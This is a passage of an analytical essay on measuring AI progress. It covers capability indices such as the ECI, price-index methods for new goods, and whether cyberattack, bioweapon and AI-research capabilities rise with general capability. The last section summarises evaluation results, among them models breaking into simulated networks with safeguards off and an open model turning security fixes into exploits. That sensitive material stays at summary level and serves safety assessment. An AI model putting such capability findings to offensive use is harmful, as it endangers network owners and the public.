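According to an online reference page about Epoch AI, Anthropic's AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly the company's own. Few results connect the public data with the private tests, so Anthropic's index and the public one aren't directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the public index and 179.4 on Anthropic's. Outsiders can't see most of the private tests, so they can't tell which skills Anthropic's index favours.

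*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's own index alongside time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Slow progress on such tasks could have little effect on an index that consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers.

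### The evidence for one underlying ability

Combining dozens of tests into one number loses little information if the tests mostly rank models in the same order. Epoch AI measured this across 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with that correlation rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time.

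The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, so a programming test predicts how models rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor in test scores. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then does the same for the remaining variation. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics test to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it works like a general average.

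Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied the same technique to publicly available models in 2024 and also found that a few components explained nearly all of the variation. Epoch AI's version covers newer models and harder tests. Its analysts had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make the data look simpler than they are.

Another check is how well the index predicts test scores. On average, the single ability explained 81% of the variation in scores for tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% for tests with more than 25.

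### Why skills might rise together anyway

These correlations describe finished models, but effective compute describes the effect of a single method. The difference matters because companies improve many skills at once. Suppose a company makes two unrelated changes every year. It adds mathematics problems to its training data, which raises only the mathematics score, by 10 points, and it improves how the model handles long texts, which raises only the recall score, also by 10 points. After five years, the company's models have gone from 20 to 70 on both tests. The two scores are perfectly correlated, and one component captures all the variation. Yet if the company had made only one of the changes each year, the other score would still be 20.

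Similarly, children's shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly across a primary school because both rise with age, but having larger feet doesn't increase a child's vocabulary.

Epoch AI's essay calls the two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent world, developers must work on each skill separately, and do so because their customers want all of them. The essay notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

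Some of the correlation comes from comparing models released at different times. Epoch AI notes that tests with sparse results from a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter check on the correlation.

Experiments that change one thing at a time provide even better evidence, and they suggest that some gains are general while others differ by skill. Extra pretraining compute helps on most tests, but reasoning training and substitutes for attention that use less compute affected some skills far more than others.

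The essay also suggests finding a test of something unusual that isn't in any training data and checking whether its scores follow the general trend. This is hard for outsiders because only the companies know what their models trained on. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual tests people hear about may not be typical.

The answer affects how to read the sixfold yearly gain. In a deep world, it would apply to a new skill that nobody had worked on. In a contingent world, it is an average over the skills that companies chose to pay for, and other skills might not improve at all. The essay treats companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as better evidence for the contingent world than anything in the benchmark scores, but notes that such training might still generalise well.

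### Different models with the same index

Models with very different strengths can have the same index value. Suppose two tests have equal difficulty and slope, and one model scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in recall while another scores 70% on both. The paper's method chooses the ability whose predicted scores are closest to the actual scores. For both models, that ability predicts 70% on each test, so they get the same index value.

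Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, for example, both have an ECI of 146.9. Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, generally scored higher than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

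Epoch AI's component analysis found the same pattern. The second component, after general ability, gave high weights to tests where a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest, which is why the title uses the word "Claudiness". The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But it matches Anthropic's well-known focus on coding agents, and it suggests this work did not make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

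Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the split between mathematics and programming persisted in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, found Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on both its general index and its coding agent index. It found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable on the general index, a difference that neither company's score reflects. The gaps between the two models' scores are small compared with the uncertainty. A buyer could reasonably choose either model, depending on whether mathematics, programming or price mattered most.

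A high index value also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The ADeLe Team, which rates test questions by the abilities they require, gives a general reason to expect such results. An average score is informative when the test resembles the conditions of use, and people now use language models for far more kinds of task than any benchmark covers.

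### Did the whole frontier speed up in 2024?

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The *Rosetta Stone* paper had found a similar break in the same month, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just under the twofold increase it required to call a change an acceleration. Its method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with steady progress, so the paper recommends using it with other evidence.

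The scores in Epoch AI's table from summer 2026 support nostalgebraist's disputed view that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only later. The rates below are rough because they come from just the first and last model in each period.

| Company | Models compared | Dates | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | May 2024 to August 2025 | 17 |
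| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | August 2025 to April 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI released 10 of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, so the record line mostly shows one company's progress.

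OpenAI's slow start partly reflects the poorly measured score of its first model, GPT-4, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that interval, OpenAI's early rate would have been about 7 points a year, still less than half its later rate.

Both descriptions can be true, because the frontier is whatever the best model can do, and it advanced faster after 2024. But Anthropic's curve is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 2024 break shows a new technique sped up AI in general. Anthropic was also catching up in 2023, which is easier than leading and may have hidden a slower underlying rate.

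Anthropic's own index gives a similar date for the company's later acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate from AECI scores, and that 1.9-fold figure is close to the 1.7-fold rise between the last two Anthropic rows of the table. METR thought AI tools had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't examine all the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

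## New goods in price indices and new abilities in AI

Economists faced a similar weighting problem long before AI researchers did. They want one number for the overall change in prices, even when some prices rise and others fall. They also have to account for products that nobody could buy before, much as AI researchers have to account for unbounded gains.

### Old baskets and new baskets

Suppose a household buys only tea and coffee, and spends $40 in each of two years.

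| | Price, year 1 | Packets, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Packets, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | $2 | 10 | $3 | 6 |
| Coffee | $4 | 5 | $2 | 11 |

A Laspeyres index uses the year 1 basket, which cost $40 in year 1 and would still cost $40 in year 2. The index is 1, so by this measure prices have not changed. A Paasche index uses the year 2 basket, which costs $40 in year 2 and would have cost $56 in year 1. The index is 40/56, or 0.71, so prices have fallen by 29%.

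The household switched towards coffee as it became cheaper, so the old basket gives the fall in coffee prices too little weight and the new basket gives it too much. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the price indices from the two baskets, which is 0.85 here.

The same arithmetic works for AI if an analyst treats a task at a fixed level of skill as a good and the compute needed to reach that level as its price. The efficiency gain is then the inverse of the index, so if the index falls from 1 to 0.1, one unit of compute does what took ten before. This analogy is for illustration, and none of the economists discussed below proposed it.

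In the earlier invented example, a new method had a 100-fold gain in mathematics and a gain of about 1.6-fold in recall, so their "prices" fell to 0.01 and 0.63 of their old levels. Suppose users spend half their compute on each task before and after the change.

| Index | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Paasche | 0.02 | 50.8 |
| Fisher | 0.079 | 12.6 |

The Paasche gain is the ordinary mean of the two gains, and the Fisher gain is their geometric mean. Which average is relevant depends on the user. Someone who keeps asking for the old mix of work cuts their compute use by a factor of 3.1, because recall still takes nearly as much compute as before. Someone who now does far more mathematics would have needed 50.8 times as much compute to do the same work with the older method.

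The analogy with price indices is weaker for training compute than for the compute used to answer questions. A shopper can buy tea without coffee, but a training run improves many skills at once, so nobody pays for the improvement in mathematics alone. Users, however, pay separately for each answer.

### A price for something nobody could buy

Neither basket can handle a new good, because the old basket does not contain it and the new basket contains it but it has no year 1 price. In 1940 John Hicks proposed filling in the missing price with the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, call this the reservation price. People would have chosen to buy none at that price, so the usual formulas work again.

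Suppose a household starts buying ten packets of cocoa at $3 each and spends another $70 on goods whose prices have not changed. If nobody would have bought cocoa at $6, its price counts as having fallen from $6 to $3. The new basket costs $100 now and would have cost $130 before, which gives a Paasche index of 0.77. The Laspeyres index stays at 1, and the Fisher index is 0.88.

*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applied Hicks's idea to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989. The cereal was a hard test of whether new brands matter, because the company already sold plain Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Hausman used supermarket sales in several cities to estimate how purchases of each brand responded to its own price and its rivals' prices. Estimated demand for the new cereal fell to zero at $7.14, about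 twice its average price of $3.48.

The gap between those prices implies that buyers gained about $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents per American. The gain falls to $66.8 million after allowing for General Mills charging more for its other Cheerios, which it can do because some of the customers it loses would switch to the new brand. But no shop charged as much as $7.14, so that estimate relies on extending the demand curve beyond the data. Its 95% confidence interval starts at $4.75.

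Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal sales. Hausman calculated that if they were all like Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal price index that ignored them would be about 25% too high, or 20% with the allowance for higher prices. The Paasche formula gives the same 25% when a quarter of spending goes to goods whose price has halved, while the Fisher formula gives about 12%. The Paasche figure is higher because it uses the new basket and values every box as if its buyer would have paid nearly $7.14, when many would have stopped buying at $4 or $5.

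In a comment published with Hausman's chapter, Timothy Bresnahan doubted that such a "me, too" product could be so hard to replace. To estimate a demand curve, an economist has to separate price changes caused by costs from those caused by demand. Hausman assumed that shifts in demand were unrelated across cities, so a price change that appeared in all of them had to come from costs.

A national advertising campaign breaks this assumption. It raises sales and prices everywhere at once, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The estimated demand curve is then too steep and the reservation price too high. Bresnahan's objection is serious because this error would produce a large gain like the one Hausman found.

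Hausman's work was part of the evidence behind the Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate on the official consumer price index. The commission estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. New products and better quality accounted for 0.6 points. The rest came from shoppers switching to cheaper goods and shops.

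An error of 1.1 points a year adds up to 14% over twelve years. The US government adjusts pensions and tax brackets for inflation, so the commission expected the error to add over $1 trillion to the national debt by 2008. A small yearly bias in a measure of AI efficiency would compound in the same way.

### Pricing the service instead of the product

Economists can sometimes avoid using a reservation price by measuring what a product does. In his 1996 study of lighting, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus priced light rather than the lamps that produced it. He experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

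A lumen-hour is the light from one lumen sustained for an hour. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so it must burn for about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, while a 60-watt bulb giving 860 lumens takes about 70 minutes. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* reports Nordhaus's estimates that a sesame-oil lamp produced 0.06 lumens per watt, the electric bulb of 1883 produced 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68. Prehistoric people had to work about 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to get 1,000 lumen-hours.

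Nordhaus found that conventional price indices overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The indices tracked the prices of particular lamps and fuels, so they missed most of the saving when people switched from one kind to the next. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a later study of the United Kingdom, found that lighting in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it did in 1800.

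A fixed test score can serve as a unit for AI, as the lumen does for light. Gundlach and colleagues used this approach to track the falling cost of reaching a given score. It works when the older method could also reach the score. About 66 candles give as much light as one 60-watt bulb, but no number of candles can run a television. When the older method can't do the task at all, the analyst faces the new-goods problem again.

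Scores also can't be added the way lumens can. Two identical lamps give twice as much light as one, but two models that each solve 30% of a test may not solve 60% between them, because they may solve the same problems. "Price per point" therefore has no fixed meaning, so the analyst has to choose a score and find the cheapest way to reach it.

### Feenstra's correction

Hausman needed a full demand curve to value one cereal, which is impractical for an agency that tracks thousands of new products. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, developed a simpler method and applied it to US imports of six manufactured goods. It requires only the share of spending that goes to new goods and the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily buyers replace one good with another. If s is 3, a 1% rise in a good's price relative to another's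 lowers the relative quantity sold by about 3%.

The method assumes that s is the same for every pair of goods. The cost of a given standard of living is then

cost = (sum of b_i × p_i^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

Here p_i is the price of good i, b_i reflects how much people like it, and each good's share of spending equals its share of the sum. Suppose old prices don't change and new goods take 40% of spending. The old goods then make up 60% of the new sum, so the sum has grown by a factor of 1/0.6. Raising that factor to the power 1/(1−s) gives the change in the cost of living, a factor of 0.6^(1/(s−1)).

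If the prices of old goods have also changed, the analyst multiplies this result by an ordinary price index of the goods available in both years. If some old goods have disappeared, the analyst first divides 0.6 by the share of spending in the earlier year that went to the goods that remain.

| s | Index multiplied by | Equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.006 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
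| 3 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 6.6 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Spending on new goods is 40% in every row, yet the gain ranges from 1.1 to 165. Its size depends mostly on s.

The reservation price in this model is infinite because some buyers remain at any price. The gain is still finite as long as s is above 1, because so few buyers remain at high prices that the total benefit has a limit. When a new good takes a small share of spending, each dollar spent on it brings a benefit worth about 1/(s−1) dollars, or 50 cents if s is 3 and $2 if s is 1.5.

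The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Diewert and Feenstra compared two shapes using data on 19 varieties of frozen orange juice sold in one Chicago-area shop. Feenstra's method gave an s of 6.6 and a gain to customers of 0.83% from two new varieties. A more flexible formula, which allowed some varieties to be closer substitutes than others and made every reservation price finite, gave a gain of 0.13%.

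Part of that sixfold difference arises because Feenstra's curve never reaches zero, and the rest because buyers are more willing to switch in the flexible formula's estimates. Hausman found something similar for the cereal, where a model with one s for all brands gave a gain about three times as large. That model treats Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios as no closer a substitute for Honey-Nut Cheerios than for Shredded Wheat. Diewert and Feenstra still think Feenstra's method is the practical choice for statistical agencies, because the flexible one is much harder to estimate.

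### New abilities as new goods

Feenstra's correction can be extended to AI by analogy. In an invented example, a new method does familiar tasks with a tenth of the compute, and users spend 40% of their compute on tasks that no model built with the older method could do. The total gain is 10 × 1.3, or about 13, if s is 3, and 10 × 2.8, or about 28, if s is 1.5. The correction replaces the arbitrary number chosen for proof-writing in the earlier example with s and the share of compute spent on new tasks, both of which researchers could try to measure.

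This approach doesn't guarantee a finite answer. Someone who needs a proof may get no use from any amount of additional recall. If s, the elasticity of substitution, is 1 or less, no amount of the old tasks can make up for the missing one, and the gain is again unbounded. Whether a new ability has a finite value therefore depends on what users would accept in its place, which test scores don't measure.

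Hicks's price and the compute-equivalent gain also measure different things. Hicks's price is the most that anyone would have paid for the result, which is usually finite because people have budgets and alternatives. A mathematician who wants a proof can hire another mathematician, so that fee caps Hicks's price even if no older model could write the proof with any amount of compute.

Finding a Hicks price requires a demand curve, which benchmarks do not provide because they measure what a model can do, not whether anyone would buy it. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) comes closer by estimating demand from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Perceived quality was strongly associated with benchmark scores, reasoning ability and how much text a model can take in, but visitors' tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, length and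 formatting. Visitors do not pay for each answer, so their votes show which answer they prefer but not the price at which they would give it up.

Usage data could at least supply weights. If AI companies published how much compute their customers use for programming, translation and other tasks, an analyst could weight the gain in each skill by its share of compute instead of its number of tests. The weights would have to change over time, because customers shift their use towards whatever a new model does well. Compute shares are also an imperfect substitute for spending shares when customers pay a flat monthly fee and never see the cost of a single task.

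Another approach is to build an index by measuring each method against the one before it and multiplying the gains. A new task joins the index once two methods can do it, so the index leaves out the gain from first being able to do the task, just as changing the baseline left out the jump in proof-writing. Bresnahan criticized official price indices for a similar omission, saying they treat new goods as irrelevant in their early stages.

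### Price indices for language models

Recent price indices for language models show how much linking can miss. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month and includes a new model only from its second month. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared this approach with a hedonic index, which uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality. The data contain 21,024 list prices from 86 providers, and the measure of quality is one capability score per model, estimated from benchmarks much like the ECI. The regression is

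log price = a + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure changes in the price of a fixed level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%). The average list price in the sample rose slightly, so the quality-adjusted fall came entirely from better models.

The matched-model index fell so little because companies rarely changed the price of an existing model and instead released better ones at similar prices. Half of the hedonic index's total fall came in two months, February and September 2025. The main new models in February were DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and in September they were two small versions of GPT-5. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in those months. From January to July 2026, the hedonic index did not fall.

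The 40% yearly fall in Zhu's index is far smaller than the falls Epoch AI found for fixed test scores. Epoch AI's studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers all models on sale. They also cover different dates and scores. In Zhu's data, even the cheapest models above the January 2025 median capability fell in price by only about 37% a year. According to Zhu, an earlier OECD index, which also covered models for other media, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025.

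The measured price decline also depends on how models are weighted. Zhu had usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. In 2025 the hedonic price of these models fell about 7-fold with equal weights and about 21-fold when models were weighted by the tokens they produced. The intervals around both figures are wide and overlap. Over the same months, the matched-model index for the group rose.

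Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which accounts for longer answers, but could not establish that it had fallen. The token counts came from one round of measurement in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months, so the data could not show changes in how many tokens a model used.

A hedonic index assumes that new abilities are more of the same thing. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable typically costs about 1.75 times as much. Extending the regression line can therefore give a price for a level of capability that no model had yet reached. This has the same drawback as the straight line in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which turned every new ability into a finite gain.

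The size of the fall depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that six of the ten tests linking older and newer models might have leaked into training data, but removing them hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.998). Without correcting the capability estimates for measurement error, the yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%. The correction used for the main estimate reduced the effect, and its interval then included zero change.

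Methods for handling new products are still developing outside AI too. Diewert and Shimizu (2026), in *Scanner Data, Product Churn and Quality Adjustment*, compared several methods on two years of Japanese laptop sales, where new models quickly replace old ones, as in AI. Their data included the quantities sold as well as the prices. For most language models, only the companies know the quantities.

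## Whether dangerous capabilities rise in step with general capability

Safety evaluators focus mostly on three skills, which they care about far more than customers do: attacking computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and carrying out AI research without people, which could let AI speed up its own progress. If these skills rise in step with general capability, governments and companies can use an index such as the ECI to tell when a dangerous model is close. Otherwise, a model with an unremarkable index value could still be dangerous.

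### Residuals, breaks and lags

An analyst can test this with a regression. It needs many models, each with an index value and a score in the dangerous domain:

domain score = a + b × index + e

Here b is the typical rise in the domain score for each index point, and e is the residual, the part of a model's score that the index doesn't explain. Suppose models with an index of 150 score 60% on a cyberattack test and models with 160 score 80%. A model with 155 should score about 70%. If it scores 62%, its residual is −8 percentage points, which could be noise. If every model from one group of companies has a negative residual, something besides general capability is lowering that group's scores. If residuals are small until a certain month and large and positive afterwards, scores in the domain have risen above their earlier trend.

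A strong correlation between dangerous and general capabilities proves little on its own about whether they rise in step, since nearly all scores rise over time. It can also leave large prediction errors. The ECI explains 81% of the variation on tests with many scores, so its typical error is 44% of the standard deviation between models. If it fit a cyberattack test equally well, and scores on that test had a standard deviation of 20 points, its predictions would typically be off by about 9 points.

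Regression also assumes that an index point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do. If index points become harder to earn near the top, a straight-line fit can show a break even when nothing unusual has happened in the domain.

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones gets around this problem. If cyberattack ability depends only on general capability, in whatever way, then an open model that matches the best closed model of four months ago on the general index must also match it at cyberattack. This comparison uses only the order of the scores, so the size of an index point doesn't matter. If open models' lag at cyberattack clearly differs from their lag on the general index, general capability can't be the whole explanation.

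### Cyberattack

Published figures suggest that open models lag further behind on cyberattack skills than on general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind on general benchmarks. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) had put the gap on Epoch AI's cyberattack version of the ECI at more than twice that.

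These two figures describe different models, though. Barry's best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only on 4 November. The lag also depends on the date on which the analyst measures it. Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Counting from that day, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights and 93 days by 3 December.

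Two government bodies have tested one open model, GLM-5.2, more closely. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared its general and cyberattack abilities with those of earlier American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares it with closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. The table shows these results beside the other figures.

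| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyberattack | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
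| Barry | Cyberattack | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's results point the opposite way from the headline comparison. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall but like Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 at cyberattack, so it was closer to the frontier in the dangerous domain. This is the fairest comparison in the table because it is the only one in which a single evaluator compared the same model on both kinds of test. But it covers only one model, and the choice of tests could explain the two-month difference.

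Whether a test is public or private may affect the measured lag more than its subject does. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on material close to a public benchmark, deliberately or not. General indices rely heavily on public tests, so they may make open models look more up to date than they are. If so, the longer lag on cyberattacks partly reflects the true general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a new test that asks questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and a lag that long on a harmless skill fits this explanation.

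AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show that cyberattack involves more than one skill. The Last Ones, a simulated network, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI treats results on simulated networks as weaker evidence than results on short tasks because it has fewer networks.

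Price differences also make the lag harder to interpret. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could give V4-Pro about 70 times as many tokens as Opus. AISI gave every model the same token limit, although such limits greatly affect the measured ability of closed models. More tokens may not have helped V4-Pro much on The Last Ones, where it stopped earlier than a closed model seven months older, but they would matter more on tasks that allow many independent attempts.

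#### Jumps in the trend

The pace of progress may differ too. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the length of attack task a model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot, based mostly on software tasks, showed a doubling every four months. At these rates, task length would grow about 4-fold in a year for attack tasks and 8-fold for METR's tasks. However, AISI's estimate for cyberattack tasks is 4.7 months, between the other two, so the choice of tasks could explain much of the gap.

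The averages hide some sudden increases. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, and it warns that the result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. If open models take longer to do this than they took to match earlier closed models, their lag in cyberattack ability will grow month by month while their general lag stays the same.

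Another jump came at the end of the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Steady progress on the individual steps of a long task can produce what looks like a break in the trend, with models going from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. If an attack takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, the attack succeeds in fewer than one run in 100. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds in 86% of runs. An index built from shorter tasks would show only a modest rise between those two models. The jump is still real for someone defending a network, because an attacker has to complete every step.

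GLM-5.3 is another reason to be cautious about relying on prediction loss. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built the model on GLM-5.2's base model and credits later training with all of the improvement, including cyberattack abilities that the company called emergent. Because the two models share a base, loss measured before that training is the same for both. A model half a year behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

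### Biology

Evaluators usually test models' biology skills with questions, because having them work with real pathogens would be dangerous. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that novices using AI models were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

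Whether scores on tests of dangerous capabilities rise with general capability depends on whether the danger comes from stored knowledge or from reasoning. Stored knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so developers can control it by choosing the training text. Reasoning improves with nearly everything developers do, so a risk that depended on it would rise with general capability whatever text they left out.

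O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on tests of dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the removed knowledge during further training on such material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Two models with the same general ability can therefore differ greatly in dangerous biology, and a regression on the index would miss that difference.

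In the same experiment, the filtered models could use the relevant information when it was in the prompt. A model that searches the web or reads papers can also get this information, so filtering protects less as models become better at finding and combining documents. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.

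A model that gives good written answers also does not necessarily help a novice complete an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work that resembled the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on most individual steps. Its success rate at growing cells was 69%, compared with 55% for the internet-only group, though chance could explain that difference.

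So few people finished the series that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, the trial is a reason to doubt that a model that beats virologists on a written test helps a beginner by the same amount. The index may therefore track written test scores well but be a poor guide to the risk.

Open models seem to be close behind in biology too. The European organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyberattack tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

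### Automating AI research

The best-known measure for AI research is METR's time horizon. Its trend is robust, but its exact values are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

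The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the title of METR's 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues also say that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

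Research ability seems to lag behind the index where it depends on judgment. The models that designed no useful evaluations for METR kept improving on checkable tasks, so an index made mostly of such tasks would overstate their ability to do research.

Analysts have used ECI values to predict METR time horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, these predictions are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's figure.

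Much of that difference is in level, which METR would expect. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A constant factor of 33 would not matter for an early warning, since an analyst could divide by it. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which is more damaging. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, and the mix of work inside a company can change, but a regression would show the same growing gap if real research did not keep pace with the index.

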